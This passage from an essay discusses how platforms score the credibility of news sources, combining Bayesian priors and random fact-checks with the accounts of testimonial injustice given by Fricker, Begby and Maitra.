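Their formula doesn't fade the imaginary checks in the prior, so the starting score permanently affects the result. For an 80% accurate source with a very long record, the weighted results come to about eight true and two false. The score then settles around 80% with a Beta(8, 2) prior and around 50% with a Beta(2, 8) prior. A platform that fades old verdicts therefore has to choose its prior with particular care, or replace it as it learns more about similar sources.

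### When a low score wrongs someone

The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007), in her influential account *Testimonial Injustice*, argues that hearers must match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth. A speaker who gets less has a credibility deficit. If prejudice causes the deficit, the hearer does the speaker a testimonial injustice, wronging them as someone who knows things.

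Fricker's main example is the trial of Tom Robinson, a Black man falsely accused of rape in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The evidence shows that the attacker led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the white jurors' prejudice keeps them from believing him. She calls this injustice systematic because the same prejudice also harms him in other parts of life, such as work and politics. Other testimonial injustices are "incidental", as when a journal's referees are dogmatically prejudiced against one research method.

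In another of Fricker's examples, a philosopher doubts an ethicist's views on ethics because a website wrongly lists him under medical sciences. Fricker thinks this honest mistake does the ethicist no testimonial injustice, even if the philosopher searched the web carelessly. By that standard, a source that gets a low score because it fails three random checks through bad luck does not suffer testimonial injustice either. But a designer who gave immigrant-run newspapers a low starting score out of contempt for immigrants would wrong the people who write for them.

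The trust cycle can produce something similar to prejudice even when nobody involved dislikes the source. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) describes prejudice as a failure to respond properly to evidence. A low score that stops further checks has a similar fault, because it no longer changes with the facts.

Fricker says that hearers can give each speaker the credibility the evidence supports, so credibility isn't a scarce good that has to be shared out fairly. That holds for belief, because trusting one speaker takes nothing from another. But checks and places near the top of a feed are scarce, so a platform has to share them out as well as form accurate beliefs.

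### The defence of distrust

In *The Epistemology of Prejudice*, Begby argues that people can hold prejudices without reasoning badly. He reworks an example about Solomon, a boy from an isolated village where everyone says that women are less intelligent than men and the women he meets seem to confirm it. At university, Solomon meets many brilliant women. Begby points out that this needn't change Solomon's mind about women in general, because universities select for intelligence.

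Solomon is reasoning about selective labels. A reader who distrusts a website could dismiss its good stories in the same way, by supposing that friends share only the best ones. Random audits remove this excuse because they don't favour the best stories, but a strong prior still affects the reader's estimate. A reader who starts with a Beta(2, 8) prior and raises their estimate of the site's accuracy from 20% to 38% after three true checks has made no error in reasoning.

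One reply is that Solomon should have looked for better evidence. Begby accepts that this has some force, but says that everyone neglects evidence they could find. Most people who distrust used-car salesmen, for example, have never checked whether the stereotype is true.

Readers also don't owe everyone the time it takes to check their claims. Maitra (2010), in *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, imagines Zara, who has more news than she can read and deletes anything by a supporter of the Tea Party, an American conservative movement. One of these writers is trustworthy. Maitra thinks Zara may be depriving herself of knowledge but does the writer no injustice, because she has no duty to assess him. Jurors do have that duty, because they accepted it when they joined the jury.

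Fricker and Begby both allow people to rely on stereotypes that are generally reliable, and Fricker says that a buyer who mistakenly doubts an honest used-car salesman does him no wrong. They disagree about what someone owes to a source that might be an exception, when a check could settle the matter.

Maitra gives the example of Arthur, a self-taught Black accountant in a segregated society where most Black people have been denied an education. An employer relies on the accurate generalisation that Black applicants lack the training, and doesn't give Arthur even a trial. On Fricker's account, the employer has made an unlucky mistake. Maitra thinks there is reason to call it an injustice, since Arthur suffers the same harms as a victim of prejudice. She also thinks a police officer can wrong a crime victim by dismissing her because of her shifty manner, without trying further to find out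 whether she is lying.

In his book *Prejudice*, Begby argues that people can be morally responsible for harm even if their beliefs were justified, so victims don't have to prove that someone should have known better. On this view, a platform may still owe something to a source even if the low score it gave that source was reasonable.

Suppose 100 new websites belong to a group in which 20 are 80% accurate and 80 are 20% accurate. Before any checks, the right score for each is 32%. If the platform checks three random claims from each site, 300 in total, and promotes those with at least two true claims, it will find about 18 of the 20 good sites and mistakenly promote about eight of the bad ones.

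If the platform skips the checks and leaves every score at 32%, the good sites have no grounds for complaint on Fricker's account, provided that prejudice played no part. Maitra's arguments suggest that they might have some, because a platform that publishes ratings has taken on a role more like a juror's than Zara's, and its scores can drive away most of a source's readers. But using 300 checks on these sites would leave fewer for claims that might do more harm.
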